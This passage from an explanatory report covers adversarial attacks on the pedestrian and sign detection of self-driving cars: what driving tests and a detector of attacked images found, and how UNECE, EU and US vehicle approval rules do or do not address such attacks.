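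The driving score is a poor measure of danger in other ways too. Under the strongest electromagnetic attack, Transfuser scored 0.26 because it stopped after 3 metres, and it hit no one. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, yet it scored 100 in three of the attacked runs.

Sahu and colleagues also trained a network to recognise attacked images, and it could signal the car to stop safely. The network classified every test image correctly, but the test used the same three attacks as training, and none was designed to evade the network.

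### Tests on commercial vehicles

Researchers have tested attacks on commercially available vehicles, but mainly on their recognition of traffic signs. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so an attack that hides a sign has to work every time the system could detect it. This suits signs because they stay in one place, whereas a pedestrian might be somewhere else a second later.

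None of the driving tests described here attacked a commercial vehicle's detection of people while it was driving itself. The tests also can't show whether anyone has tried such an attack on a public road. An attack could be hard to recognise afterwards, because a missed detection caused by a patterned shirt leaves much the same evidence as an ordinary one. Investigators would need the camera images and would have to test whether the car detects the same person in other clothes.

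### What approval rules require

The United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They are not yet in force. UN News (2026) expected them to take effect within about a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

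Manufacturers will have to show, using simulations, track tests and trials on real roads, that an automated vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human driver. The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data, which could help investigators recognise an attack. The regulation centres on a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. A safety case can cover adversarial attacks, but only if the manufacturer or the authority treats them as a hazard. The human-driver standard is a good reason to do so, since a competent driver would see a pedestrian in a patterned shirt. However, a vehicle could match human drivers on average and still protect cyclists poorly.

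UN Regulation No. 155, in force since 2021, requires vehicle manufacturers to assess the risk of cyberattacks, take measures against them and test whether those measures work. The threats listed in its original text mostly concern a vehicle's software, data and communications. The regulation specifies no test with adversarial patterns and doesn't require separate results for pedestrians, cyclists and cars.

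*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has set the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and its current version dates from March 2026. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses adversarial inputs more directly. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against "adversarial examples" where appropriate. However, Article 2 exempts AI covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act, including Article 15. Lawmakers only have to take such requirements into account when they write future vehicle rules. Article 15 also doesn't require separate results for each type of road user.

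In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of seeking approval before sale. The 2024 standard on automatic emergency braking, which most manufacturers must meet by September 2029, tests braking for vehicles and pedestrians separately. In one pedestrian test, a child-sized dummy runs out from behind parked cars. The standard includes no tests with cyclists or adversarial patterns.
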